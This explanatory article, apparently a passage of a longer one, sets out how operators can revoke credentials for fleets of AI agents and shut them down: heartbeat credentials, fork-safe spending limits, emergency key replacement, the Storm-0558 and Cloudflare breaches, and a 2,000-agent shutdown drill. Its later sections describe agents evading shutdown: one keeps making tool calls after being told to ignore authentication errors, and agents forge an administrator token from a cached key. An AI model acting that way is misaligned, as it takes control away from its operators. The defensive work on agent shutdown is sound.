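Here, reach means all the agents connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid delegations. The algorithm lists these agents with and without the edge, then compares the two lists. In the example, the lists are identical, so no agent loses its authority.

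Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn edge would stop the document and translation agents unnecessarily. Revoking only the agents in the company's own systems would miss a sub-agent at the payment processor. Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, their method always kept the agent working, while revoking the whole branch always stopped it.

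When a team withdraws several delegations at once, the software needs to calculate their effects together. If the team withdraws both orchestrators' delegations and the software checks each withdrawal separately, each check will count the other delegation as a remaining source, and the document agent will keep access that nobody authorises. On random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

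For 2,000 agents, finding the affected ones took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. But if somebody had hijacked the document agent itself, this method would be the wrong choice, and the team should revoke the agent completely, however many orchestrators still authorise it.

### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

The methods so far require news of the revocation to reach each service. A heartbeat credential instead stops working unless something keeps renewing it. Deochake, who works at the security vendor SentinelOne, describes a version for agents and their sub-agents in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026):

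1. Every ten seconds, the parent agent signs a short statement of the current time period, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random challenge.
3. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and refuses it if it is more than 30 seconds old.

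The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If the operator stops the parent, its sub-agents lose access within a fixed time:

```
longest remaining access = maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error
                         = 30 seconds + 10 seconds + clock error
```

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. In a test with a shorter, 20-second limit, stopping the top agent in a four-level group of 49 cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The paper's claimed improvement is 90-fold over one-hour tokens, but only about sevenfold over five-minute tokens.

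If each of the company's 2,000 agents makes five calls a second, the fleet could still make 400,000 calls in 40 seconds. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls at 100 calls a second.

Lost heartbeats also stop legitimate agents, but in a simulation that dropped 10% of the messages, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. Clock errors matter more, because a service whose clock is 30 seconds slow accepts old heartbeats for up to 70 seconds.

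The published check also covers only the immediate parent. If a hijacked coordinator kept running after its parent stopped, it could apparently keep signing heartbeats for its workers unless services checked every level. The invented company could avoid this by having one staff-controlled service sign the heartbeats for the whole fleet.

### Copies and restored versions

Copying an agent can multiply its spending limit, and so can starting sub-agents. Suppose a billing agent may refund $500 in total and has already refunded $200. If the orchestrator makes two copies and gives each the original limit, the copies can refund another $1,000 between them. If an administrator restores the agent from a backup made before the refunds, the restored version may have its full $500 again.

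Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose keeping the limits in a ledger outside the agents. When an agent splits, or forks, the ledger divides what is left:

```
limit of copy 1 + limit of copy 2 ≤ original limit − amount already spent
```

The two copies would share the remaining $300, and the ledger would deactivate the original in the same step, so all three could never spend at once. A restored version gets a new identity and needs a new authorisation, even if its code is identical, and restoring it doesn't bring back money already spent.

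Each agent's record also lists all its ancestors. If the company revokes an ancestor, the broker refuses each descendant at its next request, including any copy that was offline during the revocation.

The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. A simpler rule that compared each new version only with its parent's limit got 29 right, and one of its errors let sibling copies each take the full amount. Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and the ledger always recovered with exactly one active version.

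The prototype doesn't verify who is calling, though. An exact copy that also had the original's private key could pose as the original. The two would presumably share the $300 limit, so the copy wouldn't increase it, but the company couldn't tell which one had spent the money.

All four methods remain prototypes, and they rely on different components.

| Method | What has to be honest and work correctly | If the network fails | Tested on |
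|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation from the root | The ledger, the issuer and every service's fence, with no service missing from the list | The checker can't confirm the shutdown | 17 scripted cases |
| Withdrawing one delegation | The organisations that sign delegations, and a complete record of them | Services may act on old information | Replayed runs of controlled workflows |
| Heartbeats | The parent's signing key and the services' clocks | Agents lose access within the usual limit | Test agents and simulated networks |
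| Limits that don't multiply | The ledger, and a broker that agents can't bypass | The broker refuses new actions | Scripted cases, some using two public agent programs |

The company can use the main ideas before finished products are available. Its broker can keep a shared refund total, and its orchestrator can give every restored agent a new identity.

### Replacing a stolen signing key

A stolen signing key defeats most of these measures, as well as short token lifetimes. The thief can write a later expiry time into a token or create a new one every five minutes. An issue-time cutoff doesn't help either, because the thief can give the token an issue time after the cutoff. A service that asks the issuer about each token could detect a forgery, but only if the issuer keeps a record of every token it has signed.

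Heartbeats have the same weakness. Deochake acknowledges that a thief with the parent's signing key can keep forging heartbeats until somebody updates the public keys that services have stored. Deochake proposes keeping the signing key in protected hardware.

Replacing a signing key in an emergency takes several steps:

1. **Create the new key somewhere safe.** If the thief still controls the old server, a new key there will be stolen too.
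2. **Publish the new public key** and start signing with the new private key.
3. **Reject the old key.** The issuer removes it from its published list, and administrators tell each service to refuse it.
4. **Clear the caches.** A service that meets an unfamiliar key will often fetch the new list, but it may keep the old key as well. Federated partners need the update too.
5. **Reissue credentials** to every legitimate program, because rejecting the old key also invalidates theirs.

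In a routine key replacement, services accept both keys until the old tokens expire, so nobody notices the change. In an emergency, that overlap would leave the thief's tokens working, so the team has to accept an outage between steps 3 and 5. To check the result, the team can sign a harmless test token with the old key beforehand and later send it to every service, each of which should refuse it.

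Microsoft had to revoke one of its signing keys in 2023, after a hacking group it calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained the key. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let tokens signed with it open business email. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

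The intrusion began by mid-May, and Microsoft started investigating on 16 June, after the US State Department reported unusual access. According to Microsoft's timeline, its web email service blocked tokens signed with the key on 27 June. Microsoft finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked its remaining use with consumer accounts on 3 July. The group could therefore create new tokens for about six weeks, however quickly each one expired.

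Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but the board found that the company had stopped replacing these keys by hand after the process contributed to a major outage. The board never established how the group got the key. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents forged an administrator token with a signing key that other agents had left in a cache, so this kind of forgery no longer needs a skilled human team.

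### What Cloudflare missed in 2023

Besides replacing keys, the team has to find every other credential that an intruder could use. In October 2023, attackers broke into the support system of Okta, which provides login services to other companies, and obtained credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare. Cloudflare had thousands of credentials to replace, and it missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

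According to a report Cloudflare published in February 2024, an attacker began using the missed credentials to explore its systems on 14 November, and soon reached its internal wiki and its database of software bugs. The attacker created a new user account on 16 November and installed a remote-control program on 22 November. An automatic alert went off on 23 November. Staff disabled the stolen service account after 35 minutes and found the attacker's new account 48 minutes later, but they didn't remove the remote-control program until about 20 hours after the alert.

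Cloudflare found no effect on customers' data or systems. It still replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the machines in its global network. The main effort lasted until early January.

Revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, so believing that a credential is unused is a reason to revoke it first. The attacker's new account is also a warning for anyone running agents. It wasn't among the leaked credentials, so replacing them all on 17 November would not have removed it.

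### A shutdown drill for 2,000 agents

Suppose the invented company discovers that an unknown number of its agents are sharing stolen credentials, and decides to stop the whole fleet. The times below are targets to practise against.

| Minutes from the start | Step | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop issuing credentials and starting agents | New tasks can't begin, and running agents can't renew their access |
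| 2 | Cut off the brokers and gateways | Refunds, database queries and calls to the model stop |
| 5 | Halt the agents and freeze their queues | Unfinished tasks stop, some of them halfway through |
| 10 | Revoke sessions and keys, and close open database connections | Other programs that share those roles or keys lose access |
| 30 | Replace the signing keys | Every program that relies on the issuer needs new credentials |
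| 60 | Search for accounts, keys and jobs that agents made | Staff may need days, and the fleet stays off |
| After the search | Restart from clean identities | Agents lose their saved conversations and notes |

The team has to stop issuing credentials first, because otherwise agents can replace them as fast as the team revokes them. Zhu and Wang's protocol likewise stops new authority before it sets up fences at each service.

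The team cuts off the brokers and gateways next because that takes only a few changes, while halting the agents means reaching 100 machines. Until those few changes take effect, a hijacked agent can keep issuing refunds. To halt the agents, the team has to set the required number of agents to zero in Kubernetes, then stop any that remain. If it only killed the processes, Kubernetes would restart them.

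Before deleting an agent, the team should save its memory and logs as evidence, without leaving a copy that somebody could restart by accident. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, handles part of this. Restarting a sandbox gives it new credentials and invalidates the old ones, and deleting the sandbox prevents a frozen agent from resuming.

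The team still has to revoke sessions after the halt, because some bypass the gateways. Deleted keys can also keep working for several minutes, so the team should check that requests no longer succeed before it declares the fleet off.

The team should create new signing keys only after the agents have stopped, since a running agent with access to the key server could take the new key as well. But if the team knows the old key has been stolen, services should reject it immediately after the gateways go down. The company doesn't need a replacement until it is ready to issue credentials again.

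Replacing the issuer's key causes the widest disruption. If payroll and the agents share an issuer, payroll stops too. The company should give its agents a separate issuer well before it needs to shut down the fleet.

The team starts its search a little before the earliest suspicious action. It lists every account, key, scheduled job, trust rule and SPIRE registration that any agent created or changed since then, and compares the list with the agent registry. It then looks for anything the unexplained accounts created, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It also asks the payment processor which refunds are still in progress.

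Restarting before the search ends could let an agent return through an account that nobody has found. After OpenAI's restart in July, its agents regained internet access within hours.

The restarted agents need new identities, new credentials and program images from before the incident. They shouldn't load old notes, which may contain keys or hostile instructions. For the old agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that stopping an agent doesn't delete its audit records. South warns that an agent's registration and trust relationships can survive a revocation, so the team should also remove the old agents from every service's access list. The company can then start with a few agents that only read data, and restore refunds last.

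### Who controls the off switch

No agent should be able to change the issuer, the gateway rules, the registry or the orchestrator's settings. An agent can interfere with a shutdown even if it has no desire to survive. For example, it might restore a blocked connection because its task is failing, or follow an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint.

Deochake tested the second possibility by telling an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue working. When the only protection was software rules around the agent, it completed 20 more tool calls after the shutdown. With heartbeat credentials, services refused all ten of the agent's attempts.

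The staff who run the shutdown also need a way to log in that doesn't depend on the systems they are turning off. If administrators use the same credential issuer as the agents, replacing its key could lock them out halfway through. A few emergency accounts with hardware keys, stored offline and tested regularly, would prevent this. Restarting the fleet should require two people, but one on-call engineer should be able to stop it, because a mistaken shutdown does much less harm than a long delay.

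The company should practise on a test fleet containing a hidden sub-agent, a queued refund, an unregistered account and a copy restored from a backup. The drill's result is the time when the last of these stops working. A team that only counted halted processes could finish in ten minutes and miss both the refund and the account.
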